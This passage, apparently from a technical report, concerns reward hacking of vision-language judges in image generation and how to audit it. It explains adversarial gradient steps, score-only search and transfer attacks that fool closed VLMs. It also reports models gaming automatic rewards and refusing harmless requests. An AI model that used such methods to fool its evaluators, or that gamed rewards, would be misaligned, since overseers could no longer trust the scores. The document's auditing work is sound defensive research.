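Part of the problem lies in the image encoder. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) looked for a single image that CLIP would match to the titles of ten famous paintings at once. The paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 for similarity to their own titles, while a meaningless image found with gradients scored 0.54 or more for all ten. The researchers connect this to a known gap in CLIP, which places images and texts in somewhat separate regions of its vector space. Even a well-matched pair reaches only about 0.3, so images unlike any photograph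 can score higher.

A language model behind the encoder might still reject such an image, as the larger models often did with misleading sticky notes. But in Earle and colleagues' work, complete VLMs chose the parents that led to the noisy patterns in the archives, so a language model is not a reliable filter.

One possible safeguard is to let the judge answer "unknown". In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave this option to seven open VLMs asked whether a particular object was in a photograph. When the photographs were 75% noise, Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" 81% of the time and Gemma-3-12B 78%. Molmo-7B chose it 16% of the time, and the other four 3% or less. When three quarters of the photograph was blacked out, no model chose it more than 9% of the time.

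The confidence a VLM states in words is not a much better warning. *Know What You do not Know* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4V, an early VLM, described an image of a sheep under increasing levels of image noise. It first reported an ear tag, then a blue blanket with 90% confidence, and declined to identify anything only when the noise was even stronger.

Lan and colleagues also found a weakness that a search could use without any noise. They took photographs that contained the object in the question and had an image editor replace it with something unrelated. The correct answer became no, but the models still answered yes in 27% to 63% of cases. When they blacked out only the object's own pixels, the models answered yes in 67% to 94% of cases. Some of this comes from the object's outline, which a black shape preserves. Blacking out the whole rectangle around the object lowered the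 range to between 44% and 84%.

Lan and colleagues attribute the remaining "yes" answers to the surrounding scene. In a search, an empty skate park could therefore get some of the score for a skateboard. It is easy to repeat the test on any judge by erasing the main object from a few correct pictures and asking the question again. Each edited picture needs to be checked by eye, because if the object is still visible, a correct "yes" would look like an error.

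### The gradient step

A small adversarial change starts from a picture that the judge rightly rejects. Let S(x) be the judge's logit for "yes" minus its logit for "no" for picture x. The normalised yes-probability rises whenever S rises. The gradient ∇S(x) contains one number for every colour value in the picture, which tells how fast S changes with that value. A common form of the step is:

x_new = clip(x + α × sign(∇S(x)))

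The sign function keeps only the direction, so every colour value moves up or down by the same small amount α. The clip function then brings back any value that is too far from the original picture or outside the range a pixel can have. Repeating the step gives a picture that looks almost the same to a person but has a higher S.

Tiny changes are enough because there are so many of them. To a first approximation, S changes by the sum of gᵢ × δᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient for colour value i and δᵢ is the change to that value. A 336 by 336 pixel image has 338,688 colour values. Suppose each gradient has a magnitude of 0.00001 per brightness level, on a scale of 256 levels. Moving every value by one level in its best direction adds about 3.4 to S, which raises a yes-probability from 0.10 to 0.77. Moving every value by one level in a random direction changes S by about 0.006, because nearly all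 the changes cancel out.

This difference explains why ordinary camera noise rarely flips an answer, while a gradient search can flip one quickly. It is also why adversarial changes are a danger mainly for searches that follow gradients.

Keeping the judge's weights secret gives limited protection. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) computed image changes on public CLIP models, then tested the altered images on closed commercial VLMs, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to make the models misidentify a person or accept forbidden content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. The attacks used only standard techniques that are about a decade old. Training a model to be honest doesn't help, because the model perceives something that isn't in the picture and honestly reports it.

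Unlike those researchers, someone searching for turtles is not trying to deceive the models. But a program that raises a CLIP score by gradient ascent and then uses a VLM to check the result performs much the same computation as theirs, so the VLM is a less independent check than it looks.

Asking the judge a different question may not help much. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) altered only the region around one object and searched for changes that would mislead a VLM in several tasks at once, such as captioning the picture and locating the object. Their method misled the model across tasks more consistently than attacks aimed at a single task. A judge that can be wrong about a turtle in a yes/no question can therefore make the same mistake when it describes the picture.

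Some exploits, however, work on only one model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues used a classifier's gradients to steer a diffusion model towards an ImageNet class, then used a classifier to choose the best of eight results. A third classifier recognised the requested class in 35.8% of the chosen images when the steering classifier also made the choice, and in 49.2% when a different classifier did.

### Searching without gradients

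A program that sees only the judge's scores can still find the direction of improvement by trial, as SPOOF does with single pixels and evolutionary search does with a whole population. It can also estimate the slope in a random direction u by moving a small distance h:

slope ≈ (S(x + h × u) − S(x)) / h

Each such estimate covers a single direction, while the true gradient covers all 338,688 colour values at once, so this approach needs many queries. LLaVA-OneVision took half a second per picture in Riise and colleagues' setup. At that speed, SPOOF's 50,000 queries would take about seven hours for one request.

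Searching for small changes that raise the score requires a precise score. With the gradients assumed above, changing one colour value by 100 levels adds 0.001 to S. At a yes-probability of 0.10, this raises the probability by less than 0.0001. Rounding the score to two decimals would hide that increase, and a plain yes or no would show no progress until the answer changed. Rounding is therefore a simple way to hinder this kind of search, although it doesn't stop larger changes, such as the borders and boxes that raised some judges' scores.

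Lin, Dong and colleagues combined the two approaches. They kept a population of altered pictures, improved each with gradient steps, and then selected, mutated and recombined the best. This way, the search doesn't depend on a single path that may get stuck.

### How the generator's range protects the judge

Most image searches control only the prompt or the starting noise, not the pixels. A trained generator produces pictures similar to its training images, so it very rarely produces static or a precisely tuned faint pattern.

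Zhang, Lin and colleagues express the goal of a guided search as a new distribution of pictures:

p_new(x) ∝ p₀(x) × f(x)^λ

Here p₀ is the generator's own distribution, f is the verifier's score, and λ sets how strongly the score counts. p₀ serves the purpose that Nguyen and colleagues wanted p(x) to serve. A picture that the generator would never produce has p₀ = 0, so the formula gives it zero probability however high its score is.

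For rare pictures, the protection depends on λ. Suppose a generator produces fooling patterns a million times less often than ordinary turtle pictures, and the judge scores the patterns 0.99 and the turtles 0.60. The patterns remain extremely rare at λ = 1 but become as common as the turtles when λ is about 28.

Freiberger and colleagues searched over free pixels and also through the decoder of Stable Diffusion, which turns 7,056 numbers into a full picture and so restricts the images the search can reach. The decoder search produced an image with similarities of about 0.33 to most of the ten titles, compared with 0.54 for free pixels. The restriction may not explain the whole gap, because the decoder search also worked without gradients. Its one image still scored at least as high on each painting's title as the painting itself did. The search didn't use the denoising steps, so a complete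 generator would probably restrict it further.

Three choices loosen the restriction. The most obvious is to search over free pixels, which can produce any image. Vector drawings allow nearly as much, since enough tiny squares can act as pixels. Even a short drawing program can produce the stripes and repeated shapes that made Nguyen's pattern networks successful, or put an optimised patch in one corner.

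Long fine-tuning can also take pictures out of the range, though this is less obvious because they still come from a generator. Training changes p₀, so pictures that were once almost impossible can become common. In one of Hong and colleagues' training runs, the measured scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. A penalty for moving away from the original generator slows this drift. Gradient guidance during generation can push pictures out of the range even without training.

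When best-of-N is used with an unmodified generator, fooling images and small adversarial changes are a minor worry. Visible faults matter more because the generator can easily produce them.

### Visible faults that the rewards missed

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards. HPS is a CLIP-based model that predicts human preferences. GDino is an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present. ORM is the fine-tuned VLM judge similar to VQAScore. The fourth reward combined HPS with GDino.

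Each reward mostly improved its own kind of score. Training on HPS raised the preference and aesthetic scores but made the pictures vivid, oversaturated and less faithful to the prompts. Training on GDino or ORM made the pictures more faithful, with simple scenes built around the requested objects, but lowered the scores for preference, aesthetics and image quality. Combining the rewards gave steadier, more moderate gains but kept the oversaturated look. Three further measures, including VQAScore, did not rise consistently under any reward.

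The structural faults that appeared under all four rewards included a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out whether the rewards could detect such faults, the researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures for the same prompts, one clean and one faulty, and counted which picture each reward scored higher. A tie counts as half in the accuracy:

| Reward | Clean picture higher | Tie | Faulty picture higher | Accuracy |
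|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |

HPS did little better than chance. ORM, the closest of these to the turtle judge, rarely scored the faulty picture higher, but it usually gave both the same score. For one prompt about shoes and a wooden chair, it gave both pictures 1.0. This is reasonable for a judge that checks only whether the shoes and the chair are there. But when training compares rewards within a group, a tie gives the generator no signal to avoid the fault.

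Hong and colleagues describe the faults as a deeper form of reward hacking, but their results suggest that training often left existing faults in place instead of creating them. On EvalAlign, a VLM-based benchmark that measures how plausible pictures are, the small Janus-Pro scored 0.76 before training and between 0.76 and 0.78 after training on any of the four rewards. Its realism score on WISE, graded by GPT-4o, rose in all four cases. The larger Janus-Pro supports their description more, because its realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47 after training on HPS and to 0.52 after training on GDino.

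The remedy for a fault such as a second head depends on whether training introduced it or it was always likely, though this makes little difference to someone using the pictures. If the reward is higher for images with faults, less training helps, but if faults don't affect the reward, only a reward that detects them will help.

### ArtifactReward, a judge for faults

Their remedy, ArtifactReward, is another yes/no judge. The VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B looks at a picture, without the request, and answers whether it contains unrealistic artifacts. Here "no" is the good answer:

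ArtifactReward = 1 / (1 + exp(log p_yes − log p_no)) = p_no / (p_yes + p_no)

This is the normalised score from before with yes and no exchanged.

Hong and colleagues optimised the VLM's prompt without training its weights. They started with a simple question about unrealistic artifacts and refined the wording automatically, using about 200 labelled pictures. Each round of the process, described in their supplement, collects the pictures that the VLM mislabels with the current prompt, has a language model suggest what the prompt is missing, and writes new versions. It then keeps the prompts that give the correct labels the highest probability for the next round. An optimised prompt lists irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

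ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, the faulty one higher in 39, and both the same in 2, for an accuracy of 0.80. In the example with the shoes and the chair, it gave the clean picture 0.75 and the faulty one 0.27. The 0.80 may be somewhat too high, because Hong and colleagues don't report a test set that played no part in tuning the prompt.

They then added ArtifactReward to each of the four rewards, and to T2I-R1, an existing training method that already combines several rewards. These are the WISE results for the small Janus-Pro, which scored 0.36 for realism and 0.38 for aesthetics before any training:

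| Training reward | Realism without | Realism with | Aesthetics without | Aesthetics with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GDino | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Realism rose in every row. Aesthetics fell wherever HPS was part of the reward, which Hong and colleagues attribute to the loss of exaggerated colour. Someone who wants a believable photograph may not mind that loss. Prompt consistency improved slightly in all five cases, by at most 0.025.

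The trade-off was sharper for the larger model. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised realism from 0.47 to 0.66 and lowered aesthetics from 0.65 to 0.58. On EvalAlign, the small model's plausibility rose to between 0.88 and 0.93 under the four rewards. Most changes on another benchmark were small gains, but a few of the larger model's scores fell slightly.

### Whether ArtifactReward can be hacked

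ArtifactReward is a VLM with a fixed question, so it probably shares the weaknesses of other judges. It misjudged 39 of the 202 pairs, even though the pictures had not been selected to mislead it. A generator trained against it could learn to produce the kinds of faults it misses.

ArtifactReward also has loopholes that don't depend on a flaw in the judge's perception. A plain grey square contains no artifacts, so ArtifactReward on its own might favour empty pictures. The instruction to ignore artistic styles could encourage a generator to draw everything as a cartoon, where a hand with six fingers might pass as style. Hong and colleagues always combined ArtifactReward with a reward for preference or content, which makes empty pictures a poor strategy but doesn't rule out cartoons.

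GPT-4o, which was not used in training, rated the pictures as more realistic in every setting, which is some evidence against serious hacking. If the generator had only learned to exploit Qwen2.5-VL, GPT-4o's ratings would probably not have risen so consistently. But both models are VLMs and may miss the same faults, and the benchmark results include no human ratings. The researchers also didn't attack ArtifactReward directly or train on it alone, so its behaviour under a stronger search is unknown.

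The most useful missing experiment would continue training well past 3,000 steps while people count the faults in a fresh sample of pictures every few hundred steps. If ArtifactReward kept rising after the fault count stopped falling, the generator would be exploiting the reward's errors. Some researchers retrain the reward during the run to prevent this, but with a fixed reward the count would at least show when to stop.

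## Auditing the winning images

People can count the turtles in 50 pictures, but not in every picture that a search returns. An audit therefore starts with quick checks that flag winners for a closer look. People then label a random sample, which is the only part of the audit that gives a rate of reward hacking.

The example here is a best-of-100 search that returned one winner for each of 500 requests, including the six turtles. The auditor needs the scores of all candidates and, for an evolutionary search, a record of each picture's parents. The auditor also needs about 50 ordinary accepted pictures for comparison, because a judge's answers also fluctuate on good pictures. The generator drew these without any search, the judge accepted them, and a person confirmed that they meet their requests.

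### Check 1: the highest scores and sudden jumps

The auditor sorts the winners by score and looks at the top 20. If a trick raises the score more than making a good picture does, the pictures that use it will be concentrated there. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) contains an example from outside image generation. The researchers used CLIP to score how well video frames matched what caregivers were saying, then looked through a random selection of the high-scoring frames. Several showed a book that the caregiver was reading aloud, so the printed words matched the spoken ones. People were still better at matching frames to speech when CLIP's score was higher, so a score can be informative overall and have such cases near the top.

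In a step-by-step search, the auditor also plots the best score over time and compares the pictures just before and after each jump. Suppose the judge's logit for "yes" minus its logit for "no" usually rises by 0.2 per generation, then suddenly rises by 3. The new feature may be a caption, or it may be the sixth turtle the prompt asked for, so a jump helps the auditor decide where to look but doesn't prove reward hacking. Best-of-N has no generations, but an unusually large gap between the winner and the runner-up is worth the same attention.

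The plot should use logits because jumps near the top of the scale are hard to see in probabilities. A rise in probability from 0.99 to 0.999 is only 0.009, but it adds 2.3 to the logit difference. This check still misses cheats that score no higher than good pictures and cheats that develop in many small steps.

### Check 2: writing in the picture

An OCR program lists the words in each winning image, and the auditor flags any that the request didn't call for. Many legitimate images contain signs or labels, so the auditor then covers the text with a plain patch and reruns the judge with the same question. Covering any part of an image can change the answer, so the auditor also tests a second copy with a same-sized patch placed away from the text. If the turtle winner's yes-probability falls from 0.94 to 0.35 with the caption covered, but only to 0.92 with the other patch, the high probability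 was due to the caption.

Inpainting, in which a model fills the gap with plausible content, works better when the writing runs across the animals. But the model may add or remove a turtle, so a person has to check the result before trusting the new score.

OCR can miss lettering as garbled as "ttutttas". Many OCR programs first detect areas that look like text and then try to read them, so the auditor should flag every detected area, even if the transcript is nonsense. This check misses marks that aren't writing. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, for example, adding boxes around objects raised some judges' scores.

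### Check 3: a slight crop, blur and recompression

This check looks for adversarial images. The auditor makes three copies of each winning image: one cropped by about 2% at each edge, one blurred by about one pixel, and one compressed as a JPEG at fairly high quality. The judge scores each copy, and the auditor records how far the logit difference falls.

A small adversarial change depends on many colour values, each shifted in a particular direction. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels and compression discards fine detail, so many of these shifts cancel out or disappear. Cropping moves the picture relative to the grid of patches that the encoder processes. None of these edits should make six clearly visible turtles much harder to recognise.

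A drop in score means little without ordinary accepted pictures for comparison, because scores also change for trivial reasons. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) edited generated pictures without making them match the prompt any less well. Four large VLMs still changed their scores for 32% to 45% of these edits when they judged one picture at a time with a plain prompt. The edits changed content, not sharpness, so the figures for blur may differ.

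A reasonable rule is to flag a winner if a change lowers its score more than it lowered the scores of 95% of the ordinary accepted pictures. For each of the three changes, the rule will also flag about one in 20 legitimate winners, or roughly 25 out of 500. These will include pictures that depend on fine detail, such as the second hand of a clock.

Captions, posters and two-headed turtles survive a slight blur, so images containing them pass the check. The check is also much less effective if the scorer already filtered each picture during the search, because the search then selected patterns that survive filtering. Running the check on a few known adversarial pictures shows how many of them it catches with a particular judge.

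### Check 4: a description without the request

In this check, a VLM describes the picture and counts each kind of object without seeing the request, because a yes/no question would reveal what the picture ought to show. A person, or a language model that sees only the two texts, then lists the facts on which the description and the request differ. For example, if the winning image for "six turtles" is described as "four turtles on a beach under a line of text", it is suspicious. The comparison must be fact by fact because a general measure of text similarity treats "four turtles" and "six turtles" as nearly the same.

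Descriptions also catch unrequested additions, which a question about the requested content would miss. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports that, during long training against a reward model, a generator sometimes added people to scenes whose prompts mentioned none and drifted towards an anime style when the prompt didn't ask for realism. A single anime-style winner isn't evidence of a bias in the judge, but if a third of the winners have that style and almost none of the unselected images do, the search has picked up such a bias.

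*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) automates this kind of tally. The VLM InternVL3.5-38B answers the same four yes/no questions about unrequested styles for every picture, so the rates are easy to compare between training rounds.

A description can leave out something in the picture, so the auditor should follow up an omission with a direct question. Text in the image can also make the description wrong, as it did with LLaVA, so the auditor should get the description from the copy with the text covered. Adversarial images can also cause wrong descriptions.

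### Check 5: reworded, reversed and contrasting questions

The auditor asks the original judge the same question in three other wordings, then asks questions whose answer should be no. For the turtles, the second set could include "Are there fewer than six turtles?" and "Are there exactly seven turtles?" If the judge accepts both exactly six and exactly seven, its yes does not depend on the count. If it accepts only the wording the search used, the search has probably exploited that wording.

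A program can work out the expected answers from the request. *DEPICT* has a VLM answer every question twice, once from the picture and once from the request alone, and scores how likely the two answers are to match. If yes and no are the only possible answers, the formula is:

agreement = p_image × p_text + (1 − p_image) × (1 − p_text)

Both p values are probabilities of a "yes" answer. For the question "Are there fewer than six turtles?", the probability might be 0.02 given the request alone and 0.90 given the picture. The agreement is then 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98, or about 0.12, so the winning image is suspicious.

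*DEPICT* also tested the effect of allowing "no" as a correct answer. The task was to pick the correct caption for a photograph from four options, and many captions contained a negation. Treating "yes" as the correct answer to every question gave 19% accuracy, which is worse than guessing. Scoring the same questions by agreement raised accuracy to 88%.

Separate questions also help when the search used a single overall score. For example, *AutoRubric-T2I* shows a picture, optimised for the preference model HPSv3, that did well on visual quality but failed on details of the prompt.

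This check misses mistakes the judge makes consistently. It also misses literal-reading loopholes if the new questions stay within the words of the request, since the poster of a cat on a skateboard passes all of them. The judge should also be asked the same questions about ordinary accepted pictures, to measure how often it gives contradictory answers when no one has searched for high-scoring images.

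### Check 6: a held-out judge from another model family

A held-out judge is one whose answers the search never used. A winner is suspicious if the original judge accepts it and the held-out judge rejects it. A person then has to look at the picture, because either judge can be wrong. In *EPIC* (2026), for example, the automatic evaluator of the GenEval benchmark rejected 227 generated pictures, and GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of them (83.7%). *EPIC* attributes the disagreement to errors by the older evaluator. If so, that evaluator rejected good pictures rather than accepting bad ones.

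Agreement between the judges is harder to interpret, because both may make the same mistake. Suppose each judge accepts 10% of bad pictures. If their mistakes are independent, the held-out judge will reject 90% of the bad pictures that the original judge accepts. If they tend to make the same mistakes, it might reject only 20%. The held-out judge's accuracy on ordinary pictures is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how often that judge will catch the original judge's mistakes.

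Two VLM judges can make the same mistake for several reasons. If they share an image encoder, they start from the same vectors, so neither can recover a detail that the encoder lost. Even different encoders may have learned from similar web captions that repeat words printed in the images, and both may then treat writing in an image as if it were what the image depicts. A judge may also have been trained on another model's labels. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that feedback from an AI model passes on that model's blind spots. *DEPICT* uses one VLM for both answers, and its paper acknowledges that a mistaken assumption can therefore affect both and look like agreement.

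The auditor should compare the judges' encoders and training data where the developers disclose them, not just the models' names. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* scored pictures with Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-38B and calculated the results separately. Separate results are more useful for an audit than an average, which would hide the disagreements. A judge is no longer held out once someone uses its answers to choose winners or adjust the search.

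### How much current judges miss

In 2024, MJ-Bench had already asked whether multimodal reward models are good judges of generated images. Khan and colleagues took some of their prompts from it and tested much newer judges. Gemini 3 Pro Image drew pictures for 750 prompts and then edited errors into them, such as a blue car in place of a red one or a shadow that points towards the light. People checked the edits and excluded errors that were too obvious. The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B, and the ranges below cover all four:

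| What the judge saw | Errors missed | Harmless edits correctly ignored |
|---|---|---|
| One picture, plain prompt | 46–55% | 55–68% |
| One picture, set criteria | 33–47% | 43–60% |
| Original and edited picture, plain prompt | 32–36% | 20–35% |
| Original and edited picture, set criteria | 18–26% | 11–19% |

An error counts as missed if a single picture's score stayed the same or, in a pair, if the judge did not choose the original as the better picture. Judges caught the most errors when comparing pairs under set criteria, but they then nearly always preferred one picture even when the two were equally good. An auditor who compares winners with unselected pictures should therefore expect many false alarms.

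Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the fewest errors in most of these settings, but its lead is somewhat uncertain because it also wrote the editing instructions. Violations of physics and common sense were the hardest errors to catch. Judges that scored single pictures sometimes mentioned an error in their explanation without lowering the score, so the explanations are worth reading. Letting the judges reason more did not reliably help.

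Other studies measure how closely judges agree with people. For *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2026) had more than 40 people compare pairs of generated pictures on several qualities. GPT-4o agreed with them best among the general VLMs, all from 2024. Its correlation with the human ratings was 0.50 for the presence of the requested objects, 0.40 for anatomy and 0.34 for style. In a separate yes/no test on rendered human bodies, people were clearly better than the models at recognising distorted anatomy.

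Scores from newer VLMs match human ratings more closely. *DEPICT* kept the VQAScore method and changed only the VLM. The rank correlation with human ratings on GenAI-Bench was 0.553 with the original CLIP-FlanT5, 0.628 with Qwen3-VL-4B and 0.698 with Qwen3.5-27B.

None of these tests used pictures that a search had selected for a judge's approval. A crude caption may be easier for a held-out judge to detect than Khan and colleagues' subtle edits, while an adversarial image may be harder. These miss rates are still a good reason not to let a VLM make the final decision.

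### Check 7: people label a random sample

The auditor draws 50 of the 500 winners at random and has human labellers decide whether each one meets its request. The labellers should not see the judge's scores. Mixing in some unselected images keeps them from assuming that every image is a winner. They also need written rules for unclear cases, such as a half-hidden turtle.

Suppose they reject 6 of the 50 winners, or 12%. The Wilson interval shows which rates among all winners are compatible with that result:

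interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.12, n is 50, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The centre is 0.147 and the half-width is 0.091, so the interval runs from about 6% to 24%, or roughly 30 to 120 false yeses among the 500 winners. The simpler formula p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n) gives 3% to 21%. It fails when the labellers find no false yeses in the 50, because it gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval extends to 7%.

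A larger sample narrows the interval. If people reject 24 of 200 winners, the rate is again 12%, but the interval runs from 8% to 17%.

The sample has to come from all the winners, because the false-yes rate among images that the other checks flagged is probably much higher than the overall rate. The auditor still needs the targeted checks, because a random sample can miss rare exploits. If 1% of winners contain a particular cheat, a random sample of 50 has a 61% chance of including none of them.

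Human labels have errors too. People miscount objects when they hurry, and they disagree on matters of taste. Parthasarathy and colleagues found that their raters agreed less on style and artifacts than on the other qualities. Two people should label each picture independently, and the auditor should report how often they disagreed.

### Why validation on ordinary images is not enough

A judge can pass a careful test on ordinary pictures and still approve many bad winners. Suppose that 0.2% of the generator's pictures are cheats that outscore every true picture, and that the judge makes no other mistakes. A validation set of 500 unselected pictures contains one cheat on average and has a 37% chance of containing none, so the judge's measured accuracy will be close to 100%.

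The best-of-100 search draws 50,000 pictures for the 500 requests. In this scenario, the judge has an error rate of 0.2% on ordinary pictures, so the chance that a batch of 100 contains at least one cheat is 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18%. Around 90 of the 500 winners are therefore false, an error rate of 18%. The labelled sample, with 6 false yeses in 50, is consistent with this rate because 18% lies within its interval.

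In an evolutionary or gradient search, the winning images may not resemble anything in the validation set. Wang and colleagues describe how strong optimisation pushes outputs into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where superficial features largely determine the score. Validating the judge on ordinary pictures doesn't measure its error rate in those regions. A better validation set includes labelled winners from an earlier run of the same search.

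### Plotting the score against a held-out measure

One sample gives the false-yes rate for only one search size. To find out whether a smaller search would have been better, the auditor finds the winners at several sizes, such as 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 candidates, and plots two curves against search size on a logarithmic scale. One curve shows the winners' average score from the judge, and the other shows a measure that the search did not use, preferably the share of winners that people accept. For training, the horizontal axis shows the number of training steps instead.

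Once the held-out measure stops rising by more than its margin of error while the judge's score keeps going up, more search has no demonstrated benefit. If the held-out measure then clearly falls, more search does harm. The point where the two curves cross has no meaning, because it depends on the scaling of the two vertical axes.

Riise and colleagues' results for best-of-N on DrawBench show how easily such curves mislead. CLIPScore guided the search, and the other two scores played no part in it:

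| Pictures per prompt | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 6.06 |
| 54 | 0.78 | 1.08 | 5.91 |
| 195 | 0.79 | 1.13 | 5.88 |
| 390 | 0.80 | 1.09 | 5.83 |

The small drop in ImageReward after 195 pictures under best-of-N may be due to chance. When Riise and colleagues used beam search with the same verifier, ImageReward rose from 1.10 at 195 pictures to 1.16 at 390, although CLIPScore climbed even higher. The aesthetic score fell from the start, but it doesn't take the prompt into account, so it can't measure whether the pictures matched their prompts. Where the curves diverge depends largely on which held-out measure is used.

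The margin of error can be larger than people expect. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* estimated that, with one picture per prompt, chance alone moved the benchmark score by about 1.3 points for SD3.5-M and 2.4 points for FLUX.2-klein. Averaging four pictures per prompt cut this to 0.6 and 1.2 points. Even with four pictures per prompt, chance could plausibly explain a difference of up to about 3 points between two checkpoints of FLUX.2-klein.

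A levelling-off in the judge's score during training isn't evidence that the images have stopped getting worse. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, the training reward and the held-out PickScore rose together at first, but later PickScore stalled or fell while the reward levelled off or fluctuated strongly.

### Exploitation and plain judge error

The share of false winners depends on how often the judge makes mistakes on unselected pictures and how much the search increases the share of such mistakes among the winners. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that help separate these two effects. Yao, Wang and colleagues studied models that answer questions about images, not image generators, so only their method carries over.

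Qwen3-VL models of four sizes were trained with cheap automatic rewards, mainly on deciding whether to answer or refuse a request that includes an image. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged their answers. The reward hacking rate is the share of all answers that the judge labelled as hacking, for example because they refused a harmless request. The newly rewarded failure rate is that share among only the answers that earned a higher reward than the answers from before reinforcement learning.

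With the crudest reward, the smallest model had a reward hacking rate of 42.6%. Its reward rose during training while the quality of its answers fell by 0.98 points on a ten-point scale. In several settings, the newly rewarded failure rate was higher than the overall rate, so the gains in reward were concentrated on bad answers. Yao and colleagues conclude that training created new failures. Their formula doesn't fully establish this, because it doesn't account for whether the earlier answer to the same question was also bad. The large judge also belongs to the same family as the trained models, and the study reports no separate error rate for it.

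For an image search, the first candidate for each request can stand in for the answer from before training. In a constructed example, a best-of-4 search runs on 200 requests, and people label the first candidate and the winner for each:

- People reject 122 of the first candidates, and the judge accepts 5 of those 122. The plain judge error is therefore about 4% of bad pictures.
- People reject 30 of the 200 winners, so the overall false-yes rate is 15%.
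- In 150 cases, the winner scored higher than the first candidate. People reject 27 of these winners, so the newly rewarded failure rate is 18%.
- For 8 of those 27 requests, the first candidate was good, and the search replaced it with a bad picture.

The last count measures what Yao and colleagues' formula leaves out. With 200 requests, the difference between 15% and 18% is too small to mean much, but 8 pictures were definitely lost. An average can hide such losses. In Yao and colleagues' study, the largest model improved slightly on average with a better reward, yet 26.4% of its answers got worse.

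These rates don't identify the cause. Some of the 27 bad winners may be ordinary miscounts that the search happened to pick. The auditor can repeat the checks on writing, blur and wording on each one. If covering a caption changes the judge's answer from yes to no in 12 of them, the search has a repeatable exploit. If none of the checks changes the answer and the turtles overlap, the judge can't count them, and removing captions won't help.

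## Repairing the judge, the reward or the search

When covering a caption changes the judge's answer from yes to no, the obvious repair is to cover the text in every candidate image before the judge sees it. This suits requests that don't need lettering, and it requires running a text detector once on each image. A search can still find marks that influence the judge but that the detector doesn't recognise as text.

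The user can also make small repairs to the judge by asking a question that rules out the unwanted reading or by using TextNorm's contrasting descriptions. Warnings in the judge's prompt have done little in tests so far. If small repairs aren't enough, the user can combine or retrain judges, change how their answers are converted into a reward, or limit how far the search goes.

### Combining several judges

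In this constructed example, three judges score four candidate pictures for the six turtles. Picture B has a caption that misleads the first two judges. For the average rank, each judge ranks the pictures from 1 (best) to 4.

| Picture | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average | Minimum | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: six turtles | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 1.67 |
| B: four turtles and a caption | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 2.00 |
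| C: five turtles | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| D: seven turtles | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 3.33 |

Averaging the scores selects the cheat, because two very high scores outweigh one low one. Taking the minimum selects the correct picture, but one mistakenly low score can change the result. If the third judge gave picture A only 0.30 because two shells overlap, the picture of five turtles would win with 0.50.

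Ranks limit how much an extreme score can count, and they work even when the judges use different scales. But the result depends on which other candidates are included. Without picture D, A and B tie at 1.67, and if only A and B are compared, B wins by two judges to one.

None of these rules helps if the judges share the error. If the caption also misled the third judge into giving B a score of 0.95, B would win under every rule. Even if the judges' mistakes are independent, three judges that each accept 10% of bad pictures will all accept one bad picture in 1,000, and a long search can find one of those.

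Averages cause a further problem in training, because the generator can improve whichever score is easiest to raise. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained the generator SD3.5-Turbo on weighted sums of four reward models. CLIP and ICT measure how well a picture matches its text, and HPS and HP predict human preferences. With one set of weights, 86% of the pictures scored higher on HPS than the original generator's, but only 47% did on CLIP, and 13% improved on all four. Tuning the weights also takes many training runs, since trying three values for each of the four weights requires 81.

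The compute used by extra judges is easier to limit in a best-of-N search, because one judge can rank all the candidates and the others need to evaluate only the top ten.

### Retraining the judge during the search

A fixed judge keeps the same weaknesses throughout training, which gives the generator plenty of time to find them. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, retrain the reward model as the generator changes. They first had another generator, Qwen-Image, draw eight reference pictures for each prompt. When the average reward of the generated pictures rises above that of the references, they treat this as a sign of reward hacking and update the reward model to lower this loss:

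loss = −average of log R(reference) − average of log(1 − R(generated))

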